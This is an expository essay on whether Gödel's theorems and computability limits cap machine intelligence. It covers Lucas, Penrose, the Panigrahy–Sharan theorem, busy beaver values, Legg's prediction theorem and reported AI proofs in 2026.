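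A similar gap appears when the mechanist adds a routine for producing Gödel formulas. To stay ahead of ever stronger routines, Lucas has to number them with transfinite ordinals, which continue the sequence of whole numbers beyond infinity, and no algorithm can name all of these. Lucas says people will use their ingenuity to invent new names when the old ones run out. He accepts that this makes his argument a scheme to adapt to each case rather than a single conclusive proof. But his reply assumes that human ingenuity can always go further than any algorithm, which is what the argument was meant to show.

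### Penrose's argument from the halting problem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the subject in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In a summary of the book, he writes that physical laws may allow processes that no computer can properly simulate, probably somewhere between quantum and classical physics, and that these processes might underlie conscious thought. His Gödelian argument is meant to show that human thought needs such processes. Unlike Lucas, he applies it to the whole community of mathematicians and bases it on Turing's theorem about programs.

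Penrose restated the argument at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman 1995), a review of that book, gives the theorem behind the argument, a variant of the halting proof. Steps 1 and 2 here present that theorem.

1. Let A be a program that halts on a pair (q, n) only if the program q runs forever on the input n.
2. Let k be the program that, for any input n, does whatever A does on the pair (n, n). As with the program Q that defeats a halting-checker, k runs forever when its input is k itself, but A can't establish this.
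3. Now suppose that A contains every method by which mathematicians can establish that a program runs forever, and that they know A is never wrong. By following step 2, they can establish that k runs forever on k.
4. A therefore didn't contain all their methods after all.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm in order to ascertain mathematical truth". Koellner points out that Gödel had already shown this. The conclusion leaves open the possibility that mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

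Feferman lists a series of errors in Penrose's treatment of the logic. For example, Penrose writes that a consistent system remains consistent when we add the statement that it is consistent. A counterexample is Peano arithmetic together with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By the second incompleteness theorem, this system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. But if we add the statement that this system is consistent, it follows that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the axiom.

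Feferman doesn't think these errors undermine Penrose's case by themselves, since correcting them would leave its main argument unchanged. He also agrees with Penrose that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but the Gödelian argument gives him no further reason to think so.

Penrose rejects the suggestion that our algorithm might be sound without our being able to know it. He argues that an algorithm for doing mathematics amounts to a set of axioms and rules of inference. We would be able to see that the axioms are true, and it is implausible that our reasoning relies on rules we would find fundamentally dubious. So we could see that the whole system is sound.

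Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replies that Penrose only considers programs that resemble textbook logic. A simulation of an entire brain, or an artificial neural network, doesn't consist of axioms and rules that anyone could inspect one by one. Logicians can construct an equivalent system that does, but its rules may be as complicated as the original program. We might use them reliably without being able to see that they are valid. The logic of this reply seems right to me, and it matters for AI because neural networks are the kind of program that Penrose leaves out.

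### Whether a mind can know which machine it is

Koellner examines these early arguments in a formal system, EAT, that extends Peano arithmetic with symbols for truth and for what the idealised mind can prove. Its axioms favour Lucas and Penrose. They assume that the mind knows every truth of elementary logic and every logical consequence of what it knows, that it never proves anything false, and that whenever it can prove something, it can also prove that it can.

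Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out what happens when one adds different versions of mechanism to it:

- Some machine produces exactly what the mind can prove. Reinhardt showed that this is consistent with EAT.
- The mind knows that some machine does this. Carlson showed that this is consistent with EAT too.
- There is a particular machine of which the mind knows this. Reinhardt showed that this contradicts EAT.

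EAT's axioms allow the mind to be a machine and to know that it is one, but not to know which one. Similarly, someone can know that one ticket in a lottery will win without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose overlooked this distinction. Since mechanism is consistent with EAT, nobody can refute it from those axioms alone. A further principle might refute it, but EAT already includes every assumption that Lucas and Penrose state explicitly in their early arguments.

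### Penrose's new argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a different argument, which many early commentators missed. It doesn't require us to discover which machine we are, or to inspect a program and see that it is sound. In Chalmers's simplified version, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures my powers of reasoning, and consider what I could know on this assumption.
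2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. Let F′ be F together with the statement "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound system gives a sound system, so I know that F′ is sound too.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove this sentence.
5. But on the assumption that I am F, my reasoning is now equivalent to F′, so I can't prove the sentence either.
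6. This contradicts step 3, so F doesn't capture my powers of reasoning. The same goes for any other formal system.

Chalmers notes that, strictly speaking, this shows only that I can't know that I am F. That would still be surprising, because it would mean that brain scientists could never discover which system we are. He considers the argument much better than its predecessors, but he rejects the premise in step 2 that I know that I am sound. He shows that this premise leads to a contradiction even without assuming that I am a machine.

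His proof applies to any reasoner that can do arithmetic. It adapts a result of Löb's, and he credits it to a suggestion by Daryl McCullough. He assumes that if the reasoner can assert something with complete certainty, it can also assert that it believes that thing. He also assumes that the reasoner knows this about itself and knows that it draws simple inferences from its beliefs. He then supposes that the reasoner is completely certain of its own consistency.

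1. Gödel's method yields a sentence G that the reasoner can prove to be equivalent to "I do not believe G".
2. If the reasoner believed G, it would believe that it believes G. From the equivalence, it would also believe that it doesn't. It would therefore be inconsistent.
3. The reasoner can follow step 2 itself, so it knows that if it is consistent, it doesn't believe G.
4. Since it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it doesn't believe G. This is equivalent to G, so it asserts G.
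5. It now believes G, and by step 2 it is inconsistent.

This proof doesn't require the reasoner to be a program. A mind that relied on exotic physics would reach the same contradiction if it met the assumptions, so Penrose can't blame his contradiction on the assumption that the mind is a machine. The proof is also a problem for Lucas, who held that Gödel's result stops only machines from asserting their own consistency. People can still have good reasons to think that they are consistent, as long as they don't treat their consistency as completely certain.

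Logicians have since tried to make Penrose's new argument precise. It seems to require concepts of truth and knowability that apply without restriction, even to statements about truth and knowability. Shapiro observes in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* that if it does require them, its premises are inconsistent. Stern shows in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalization of the argument. He finds a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but considers the resulting argument intuitively implausible.

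In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) uses a system called DTK, which allows statements about truth to apply to one another without contradiction. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid there, and DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction. This is still true under stronger principles about what the mind can prove, and Koellner gives reasons to expect the same from other plausible theories of truth. These results count against Gödel's hope that resolving the paradoxes would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. Penrose has continued to defend his argument, including in a 2006 lecture for Gödel's centenary.

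### What would follow if the argument worked

Lucas argues that for every machine there is a formula that it can't produce as true but a person can. Even if he is right, a machine could still be superintelligent. He accepts that machines may do better than human minds "in nearly all respects", and he calls the question they can't answer a niggling one. A system's inability to prove one formula about itself would not limit its skill in medicine, engineering, persuasion or the rest of mathematics.

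Lucas doesn't rule out artificial minds. He allows that people might one day build something so complex that it answers its own Gödel question correctly. He would then say they had created a mind, which was no longer a machine in his sense. Software on an ordinary digital computer couldn't qualify, because it remains equivalent to a Turing machine however complex it becomes.

Penrose's conclusion would apply more widely, because he thinks that processes beyond computation underlie conscious thought in general. Such processes might give people advantages outside mathematics. But the Gödelian argument concerns only mathematical proof, so he would need separate evidence that such advantages exist, and of their size. And if brains owe their abilities to a physical process, engineers might eventually learn to build machines that use it.

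## Why an accurate and trusted system must miss some problems people can solve

Lucas's argument works only if people can know that a machine is consistent, and he had no reliable way for them to know this. Panigrahy and Sharan, computer scientists at Google Research and the University of Southern California, explicitly assume this knowledge instead. They released their theorem as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in 2026 at the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing. It states that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, in strict technical senses of those words.

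### The three definitions

Here, an AI system is anything that takes one instance of a task and either answers it or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know". It may make random choices.

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. If it answers at random, every answer that has any chance of appearing must be correct.
- A group of people trust a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may come from a proof, from testing or from both, and it may be mistaken.
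- A system is human-level if it can solve every instance for which some person has a provably correct solution. If it answers at random, any probability above zero is enough.

A system that always outputs "don't know" is accurate. But accuracy is hard for a useful system to achieve, and none of the language models whose hallucination rates Artificial Analysis measured meets the definition. The third definition is stricter still, because a single exception disqualifies a system. Panigrahy and Sharan defend it with an analogy to chess. If a supposedly human-level system struggled with positions that most players could provably solve without much difficulty, it would arguably lack some part of human cognition.

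### The self-referring program

Their main example is the task of judging whether a program stops on every input. They call such a program "well-behaved". Let A be an AI system that outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". The simplest version of the proof assumes that A always stops and makes no random choices. It uses a program G, which works as follows:

1. G runs A on G's own code. (A standard programming technique lets a program reproduce its own text.)
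2. If A outputs "well-behaved", G goes into an endless loop.
3. If A outputs anything else, G stops.

Suppose A is accurate. If A output "well-behaved", G would loop forever and A would be wrong. So A doesn't output this, and G stops, which means G is well-behaved. A can't output "not well-behaved" either, because that would be false, so it has to output "don't know".

G closely resembles Q, the program on which a halting-checker fails. The checker fails because it has to answer, whereas A can avoid an error on G by not answering.

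This version breaks down if A might run forever on G, because G would then get stuck in step 1. The full proof avoids the problem by using traces. A trace is a complete record of one finished run of A, including the output. The new G takes a program P and a trace T as its input:

1. G checks whether T is a valid trace of A running on P. If it isn't, G outputs 0 and stops.
2. If T is valid but doesn't end with the output "well-behaved", G also outputs 0 and stops.
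3. If T is valid and ends with "well-behaved", G runs P on the input (P, T). It then outputs the word "Not" followed by whatever P output.

The first lemma is that if A is accurate, G stops on every input. Checking a finite record takes finite time, so G could run forever only in step 3. But G reaches step 3 only if A can output "well-behaved" for P. In that case, since A is accurate, P stops on every input, including (P, T), so G stops too.

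The second lemma is that A never outputs "well-behaved" for G. Suppose it did, and let T be the trace of that run. When G is run on the input (G, T), the trace is valid, so G runs itself on that same input and puts "Not" in front of the result. G's output would then have to equal "Not" followed by that same output, which is impossible for a finite text.

Panigrahy and Sharan state the second lemma for any A, but it holds only if A is accurate. Suppose A outputs "well-behaved" for every program. Then G, run on (G, T), starts a second run of G on (G, T), which starts a third, and so on forever. No run ever produces an output to contradict, and A is wrong about G. The theorem still holds because it covers only accurate systems.

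The full proof also covers systems that make random choices, because a single possible run ending in "well-behaved" would supply the trace. Its only assumption about A's design is that A is a program, so it applies to language models too.

### What trust adds

The first lemma shows only that if A is accurate, G stops on every input. A may well be able to prove this itself. But people who trust A also assume that A is accurate, so they can conclude that G is well-behaved. They have solved an instance that A can't solve, so A is not human-level.

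Someone who doubts A can't settle the matter by running the full version of G, because it accepts infinitely many inputs. The simplified version takes no input and stops soon after A does, so any person or other program can confirm that it stops by running it. Trusting A only saves the time of doing so. The analogy with chess is weak here, because a chess position is the same problem for every player, whereas G is built around A's own answer.

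If people trust A because it passed ten thousand tests, their conclusion about G is a valid deduction from a premise that only tests support. Mathematicians usually expect more before they call something "provably" true. Panigrahy and Sharan accept trust from any source, and if the trust is mistaken, the same short argument may lead to a false conclusion.

### Planning, finite graphs and harmful programs

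Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to planning, where the task is to find moves that lead from a starting state to a goal, or to prove that no such moves exist. Their program runs A on the question of whether the program itself halts. It halts if A outputs "does not halt" and runs forever otherwise. If A is accurate, it can't output "does not halt", so the program never halts. To turn this into a planning problem, they treat each configuration of the program as a state, each step as a move, and halting as the goal. People who trust A can then prove in a few lines that the goal can't be reached.

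This version assumes that A makes no random choices but allows it to run forever. A companion result allows random choices but requires A to always stop, which a time limit can ensure. In that case, a successful plan exists but A can't confirm it. The original planning problem is unusual because each state allows only one move, so its difficulty has nothing to do with choosing well.

The version for graph reachability concerns finite problems, where the question is whether a path leads from one given point to another in a graph (a set of points with connections between them). The underlying program runs A on the question "Does this program halt within T steps?" It halts if A outputs "no" and loops otherwise. An accurate A can't output "no" too early, because the program would then halt within T steps. So if A makes no random choices and runs for at most T − c steps, where c is a fixed constant,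 it has to abstain. People who trust A have a proof that the answer is "no", and this proof doesn't get longer as T grows.

A could answer correctly if it had more time, because "no" is true once T steps have passed. At a billion steps per second, the wait is about 17 minutes if T is a trillion, and far longer than the age of the universe if T is a 40-digit number. A companion result again covers the opposite case, in which a path exists, for systems that always stop within a known time.

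The theorem also extends to the kinds of property that Rice's theorem covers, and to whether a program ever enters a state that someone has defined as harmful. The argument for harmful states uses a program that runs A on its own code, does something harmful if A outputs "harmless", and otherwise does nothing harmful. It assumes that A always stops and that running A causes no harm. If A is accurate, the program is harmless, but A can't approve it.

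This version allows for an accurate safety checker but shows that any such checker must leave some harmless programs unapproved. An organisation that ran only programs the checker approved would lose the use of those harmless programs, but it would never run a harmful one.

### Calibrated answers

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider what they call calibration, a weaker condition than perfect accuracy. If A outputs "halts" with some probability p above zero, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to "does not halt". A may still abstain every time.

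They assume that A always stops, and they construct a program that runs A on itself again and again. A statistical procedure compares how often A outputs "halts" with the tosses of a fair coin. If "halts" seems to come up more than half the time, the program loops forever. If it seems to come up less than half the time, the program halts. There are four possibilities:

- If p is above 0.5, the program halts with probability at most 0.01, so A is not calibrated.
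- If p is exactly 0.5, the procedure rarely reaches a verdict. The program halts with probability at most 0.1, which is also too far from p.
- If p is between 0 and 0.5, the program halts with probability at least 0.99, so p is much too low.
- If p is 0, the program again halts with probability at least 0.99, but A never outputs "halts", so the rule for that answer doesn't apply.

Only the last case is possible for a calibrated A. The theorem also states that A always abstains, but the proof doesn't establish this, because it rules out only the answer "halts". A system that answered "does not halt" one time in five on this program, and otherwise abstained, would satisfy the definition. It would still miss the right answer, so the main conclusion holds.

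This also differs from the usual kind of calibration, which concerns averages over many cases. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast is 70%. A system that met a similar standard over many programs could still be badly wrong about this program.

### Giving the system the same premise

People solve the full version of G with a premise that A lacks. A fairer comparison would give A the premise too. Suppose A looks for proofs from a set of true axioms, and we add the axiom "A is accurate". The resulting larger system, A′, can work through the first lemma, conclude that G is well-behaved and output the correct answer. If A is accurate, the new axiom is true, so A′ still reasons only from true axioms.

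But A′ is a different program, so it has its own self-referring program, G′, which checks traces of A′. A′ can't output that G′ is well-behaved, but people who trust A′ can prove it. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the same thing happens if engineers train a new version of A to solve the old instance. The mechanist in Lucas's game faces a similar problem after adding a Gödel formula to the machine.

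The axiom could instead refer to the enlarged system itself, so that it means "I am accurate". The system could then apply the first lemma to itself and output that its own self-referring program is well-behaved. By the second lemma, no accurate system ever does this. The axiom would therefore be false, even if the system had been accurate before anyone added it. A time limit might stop the system before it reached the conclusion, but then it would abstain again. Chalmers's proof about reasoners who are certain of their own consistency has much the same structure, and a related difficulty arises when a system has to certify its successors.

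A second AI system could also use the premise "A is accurate", and it would solve G as easily as people do. So the theorem separates A from anything else that can safely assume A's accuracy, whether that is a person or another machine.

### Whether people are in the same position

A person can be in A's position without being a program. Suppose a device has a button labelled "This device will stop", and Alice has one minute to press it. If she presses it, the device runs forever. Otherwise, it stops after the minute. Bob trusts Alice never to press a button with a false label, so he can work out that the device will stop. Alice can't give this answer by pressing the button, because that would make the label false.

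Alice understands the device as well as Bob does and could tell him what will happen, so her failure doesn't show that she reasons poorly. But if we applied the third definition to her, she would not be human-level at this task, because Bob can solve an instance that she can't. She would also get into trouble if she assumed that she is always accurate. She might reason that she never presses a false label, so the device will stop, and she can safely press the button.

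Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is limited and error-prone, and say they are not arguing that it is strictly superior to AI. One objection to Lucas and Penrose is that people can't be certain of their own soundness. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem avoids this objection because it doesn't require people to trust themselves.

### Weaker definitions

Panigrahy and Sharan say that a system might have all three properties under more relaxed definitions and could still be useful in many practical applications. The third definition is the easiest to relax. A system could abstain on programs built around its own answers and still be superintelligent, so the theorem does not rule out a superintelligence that is both accurate and trusted.

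Everyday trust is also weaker than the definition requires. People who think A is almost always right can't assume it is never wrong, so they can conclude only that G is probably well-behaved.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and the paper notes that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. It also suggests, more speculatively, that programs that call the system judging them may not be far-fetched once AI systems are general-purpose. Such a program would also have to do the opposite of whatever the system predicted. A program is unlikely to do this by accident, but an attacker could write one that does. The attacker could only make an accurate system answer "don't know".

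The first version of the preprint used the words "safe" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) where the published version has "accurate" and "human-level reasoning". The published appendix still calls a system "not calibration safe". The change makes the theorem harder to misread, because "safe" meant only that the system never makes a false claim. A system could be safe in that sense and still give correct instructions for making a poison, while a harmless mistake about a graph would make it unsafe.

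## Whether limits shared by all computers cap intelligence near the human level

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem allows for a superintelligence that sometimes has to abstain. Others have used computability theory to argue for a stronger conclusion, that programs can't far surpass people or can't even match them. Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and cognitive science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, published one such argument in 2012, and Max Schlereth published another in 2025, calling his result the infinite choice barrier.

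### Bringsjord's levels of computation

Bringsjord's *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle* replies to David Chalmers, who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion (Chalmers 2010). In such an explosion, a machine more intelligent than people designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. Unless something such as a catastrophe stops the series, it leads to AI as far above the smartest people as people are above mice.

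In *The Singularity*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers finds two arguments in Bringsjord's paper. Both sort systems into levels by what they can compute. Systems at level M2 can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Systems at level M3, often called hypercomputers, could also compute things that no Turing machine can. One example would be a machine that doubled its speed at every step. The main argument is roughly as follows.

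1. Ordinary AI is at M2.
2. A system at M2 can never create a system at M3.
3. AI far above the human level would have to be at M3.
4. So no series of designs that begins with ordinary AI ever gets that far.

In the second argument, people are at M3 and AI is confined to M2, so AI never even reaches the human level.

Step 2 is right about software. If a program could write a second program that solved the halting problem, running one after the other would amount to a single program that solved it, and no such program exists. But computers can also control equipment. Chalmers points out that if nature contains processes that no Turing machine can simulate, an M2 system could direct the assembly of a device that uses them.

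Step 3 is the weakest. If people are at M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Chalmers sees no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of that level. Step 3 would be more plausible if people were at M3, but then the second argument would make the first unnecessary.

The second argument openly assumes that people can do things no Turing machine can. According to Chalmers, Bringsjord has defended this assumption elsewhere with Gödelian arguments, as Penrose did. In *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, Bringsjord also complains that AI researchers hold a "coarse-grained creed" that intelligence consists in processing information. The complaint is fair, since the creed leaves open which kind of processing people do, but it doesn't show that people do a kind that Turing machines can't.

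Bringsjord has also put the second argument more cautiously. If people exceed Turing machines, AI doesn't, and the process of creating AI is computable, then AI can't reach the human level. These conditions could all hold without contradiction, so nobody can be certain that human-level AI is possible, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to expect such a limit.

### Schlereth's infinite choice barrier

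Schlereth defines artificial general intelligence as an algorithmic system that can perform all cognitive tasks at or above the human level. His theorem is about a program π that always stops and gives an answer π(x) to each problem x in a set X. The best possible answer is Φ(x), and a loss function measures how far the program's answer falls short of it. Schlereth assumes that X is infinite, that no algorithm can list its members, and that the loss function is "semantically non-trivial". The theorem then states that for every ε > 0 there is some x in X for which

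Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) ≥ ε.

The proof sketch relies on Rice's theorem. Being within ε of the best answer on every problem in X is a non-trivial property of what a program computes, so no algorithm can decide which programs have it. Schlereth concludes that no program has this property.

This conclusion doesn't follow, and it undermines the proof, because if no program were within ε of the best answer everywhere, the property of being that close would be trivial, and Rice's theorem covers only non-trivial properties.

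There are also simple counterexamples. For example, let X be the set of programs that run forever, which no algorithm can list, and let the problem be to count the characters in each program. A character-counting program does this without error.

A sounder theorem is that every program that answers all halting questions gets at least one wrong. But general intelligence, as defined, requires only human performance, so Schlereth would also have to show that people succeed where the program fails. He suggests that people sometimes escape the limits of algorithms, as when Einstein gave up absolute time, and that they decide uncomputable questions, though they may decide wrongly. A program that is allowed to be wrong can also decide those questions by guessing. Turing argued in 1947 that machines, like people, should be allowed to make mistakes.

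Schlereth adds that a system with a fixed set of symbols can't form a concept outside that set. But Einstein defined the new concepts of relativity by combining existing symbols, and a computer can do the same with 0 and 1. Fixed rules also don't limit a universal machine to one way of working, because it can run any program, including one it has just written.

His last claim is that learning can't converge where extreme outcomes are so common that no average exists. People can't estimate the average in such cases either. The median still exists, and people and programs can both estimate it from data.

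### Why a shared limit can't rank reasoners

Bringsjord's and Schlereth's arguments both depend on people being able to do things that no computer can. The general reply is that a limit on all computers also applies to anyone whose reasoning a computer could carry out. Such a limit can't make one of these reasoners less intelligent than another, just as the speed of light limits all runners without determining who wins a race.

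If human reasoning is not computable, the limit might apply to programs but not to people. But anyone making this argument would have to prove that premise, and also show that engineers could never use the physical process responsible and how much of our thinking depends on it. In *Will AI Succeed?*, the "yes" side of a planned debate book with Bringsjord, Rapaport (2022) describes AI as the study of whether, and to what extent, cognition is computable. If only a small part of cognition were not computable, programs might still far surpass people in the rest.

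Jiří Wiedermann's argument against superintelligence relies on an upper bound that applies to people as well as machines. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, summarises the argument as placing the upper bound of human-level intelligence at a class of problems called Σ₂. This class includes some problems that are harder than the halting problem, such as whether a program runs forever on at least one of its infinitely many inputs. Wiedermann argues that even exponential growth in computing power can't help with such problems. But an upper bound doesn't show that people are close to it. They have no general method even for the halting problem, so a system could be far better than they are and still be well below Σ₂.

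### Busy beavers and the room below the limit

A shared limit could still matter if people were already close to it. The busy beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, gives one way to see how far from it they are.

When started on a tape filled with 0s, some Turing machines with n internal states and only the symbols 0 and 1 run forever, and the others halt. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

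The two-state winner has states A and B. If it reads 0 in state A, it writes 1, moves right and switches to B. If it reads 1 in state A, it moves left and switches to B. If it reads 0 in state B, it writes 1, moves left and switches to A. If it reads 1 in state B, it halts. Starting from a blank tape, it writes four 1s and halts on its sixth step, so S(2) = 6.

No algorithm computes S(n) for every n. If one did, we could tell whether any given n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that never stops. For the same reason, S eventually grows faster than any function an algorithm can compute.

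People have nevertheless found individual values. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) lists S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107, and proves that S(5) = 47,176,870. The proof came from the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration in which most contributors had no academic post. In 2024 one contributor, known only as mxdys, released the complete proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

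There are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, machines with five states. After leaving out redundant ones, the collaboration still had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. For the machines that halt, running them was enough. To show that most of the others never halt, the contributors wrote algorithms that look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts.

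These algorithms failed on 13 machines, and each of those needed its own proof. One falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

Experts had been pessimistic about such results. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

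Each further case can need new ideas because no fixed set of correct methods works for every n. If one did, it would give us an algorithm for S. A case can also depend on a famous problem. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, still open when they wrote, is false. Proving the value of S(25) therefore requires settling Goldbach's conjecture.

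The difficulties begin well before that, at six states. For some six-state machines, the question of whether they halt looks like a hard problem in number theory, and nobody knows the answer. At least one other six-state machine does halt, but after so many steps that S(6) is larger than a tower of powers 2^2^2^… whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

For large enough n, the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZF, can't prove the value of S(n). A machine can search through all the proofs in ZF and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF can't prove that it does. If ZF could prove the value of S(n) for machines of that size, it could also prove that this one never halts, because a machine still running after S(n) steps will run forever.

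Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built a 7,910-state machine whose behaviour ZF can't settle. According to bbchallenge's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind had 432 states by August 2025, and the record fell three times within nine days in October 2026, to 335, 254 and 230. The discoverers of the last two machines used ChatGPT, and Jeff Ketchersid used Claude to formalise the proof for the 254-state machine.

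The true threshold may be much lower. Blanchard and colleagues report Aaronson's conjecture that ZF can't prove the value of S(20). After a larger lower bound for S(6) appeared, Aaronson wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his guess about the threshold.

Stronger axioms raise the threshold but don't remove it. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026) reports a 493-state machine whose behaviour is independent even of set theory with a powerful extra axiom about infinite sets. Anyone who believes those axioms are consistent can still reasonably believe that a machine searching them for a contradiction runs forever.

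For every n, some program outputs the right value of S(n), since the number could be written into it, but no single program does so for all n. People have proved five values, and computability theory gives no reason to expect machines to stop there. The difficulty rises extremely steeply, though, and S(6) may be beyond both people and AI systems. Machines could also improve on people by taking less time to solve problems that people can solve in principle.

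### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

In 1936 Gödel announced that stronger systems can have far shorter proofs of theorems that weaker systems can also prove. He compared arithmetic about whole numbers with arithmetic that also covers sets of numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. At each stage, no computable function limits how much shorter the proofs of old theorems can become.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a simple version in 1971. It concerns a consistent formal system F, with listable axioms and enough arithmetic, and a statement A that F can't prove. Adding A as an axiom gives the stronger system F + A. The length of a proof is its number of symbols.

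1. Suppose some computable function f limits the savings, so that any theorem of F with a proof of length l in F + A has a proof of length at most f(l) in F.
2. For any statement B, the statement "A or B" has a short proof in F + A, because A is an axiom there.
3. If F can prove "A or B" at all, it therefore has a proof below a length that we can calculate. We could find out whether it does by checking every proof up to that length.
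4. F proves "A or B" exactly when F with the extra axiom "not A" proves B.
5. We could therefore decide, for every B, whether F + "not A" proves it. That system is consistent, because F can't prove A, and no algorithm can do this for a consistent system with enough arithmetic. So there is no such f.

If f(l) = 10ˡ, for example, some theorem of F has a proof of l symbols in F + A, but its shortest proof in F has more than 10ˡ symbols. If l were 100, that shortest proof would have more symbols than the observable universe has atoms.

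A reasoner that found good new axioms could therefore prove things in practice that another could prove only in principle. People adopt new axioms too, so machines aren't alone in having this advantage, and a proof from a bad axiom is worth little. The theorem also doesn't establish whether anybody cares about the results with the largest savings.

### Legg's theorem on prediction

Prediction is closer to everyday intelligence than proof is. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, studied its limits in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The paper considers programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and some program generates each sequence.

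No predictor learns every sequence. Given a predictor p, an algorithm can generate a sequence that p gets wrong at every digit, by computing p's prediction for each digit in turn and writing the opposite. Random predictions don't help much, because the algorithm can always write the digit that p considers less likely. The same construction would work against a person whose predictions a program could simulate.

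Legg measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The sequence that defeats a predictor p is at most slightly more complex than p, since its program only has to run p and reverse each prediction. So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would be among those it is supposed to learn.

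Such predictors exist for every n. To construct one, we build in the number of programs of at most n bits that generate endless sequences. The predictor runs all programs of at most n bits until that many have produced enough output to include the next digit. It then predicts that digit using the first of these programs whose output matches the digits so far. On every sequence of complexity up to n, it eventually stops making mistakes. So there is no best predictor, because a more complex one can always learn to predict a larger range of sequences.

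A short training program can produce a complex predictor if it learns from complex data, so engineers can meet the need for complexity without designing every detail.

Legg also shows that a single simple predictor can learn every sequence for which some program generates the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are therefore extremely slow to compute. The simple predictor works by trying an enormous number of programs, so nobody could run it for long. For anything a real system could be expected to predict, time and data are likely to be more serious limits than this theorem.

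There is also a limit on what we can prove about powerful predictors. For any suitable consistent formal system, there is a threshold for n beyond which the system can't prove that any specific program learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search for such a proof and output the predictor it was about. That predictor would then have a short description, which is impossible because a predictor this powerful must be complex. Legg estimates that the threshold is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of system, and expects the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental. These predictors still exist, and someone could build one without being able to prove how good it was.

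### AI mathematics in 2026

Until recently, the main reason to think programs could outdo the best human mathematicians was that theory left room for it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed it. Since the 744-state machine halts only if the hypothesis is false,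 the proof also shows that this machine runs forever.

Alpöge guided the approach, so this was partly a human achievement, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

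Computability theory never ruled out such results. A program that lists all possible formal proofs would eventually reach any proof that exists, although the search would usually take far too long. AI systems have now found these proofs in a practical amount of time, after generations of mathematicians had failed to. So the limits that all computers share did not keep AI from going beyond the best human mathematicians on these problems.

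Bringsjord could still maintain that people are at M3 and that their special ability matters outside mathematics. But on Penrose's view that ability should be most visible in mathematical insight, and people didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years. The evidence from mathematics may not carry over to fields such as politics or business, where nobody can check an answer line by line.

### Other possible limits

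None of this shows that anyone can build a superintelligence. Chalmers's case for an intelligence explosion relies on other premises, for example that more intelligent systems are correspondingly better at designing their successors. A shortage of resources or a decision not to continue could stop the process.

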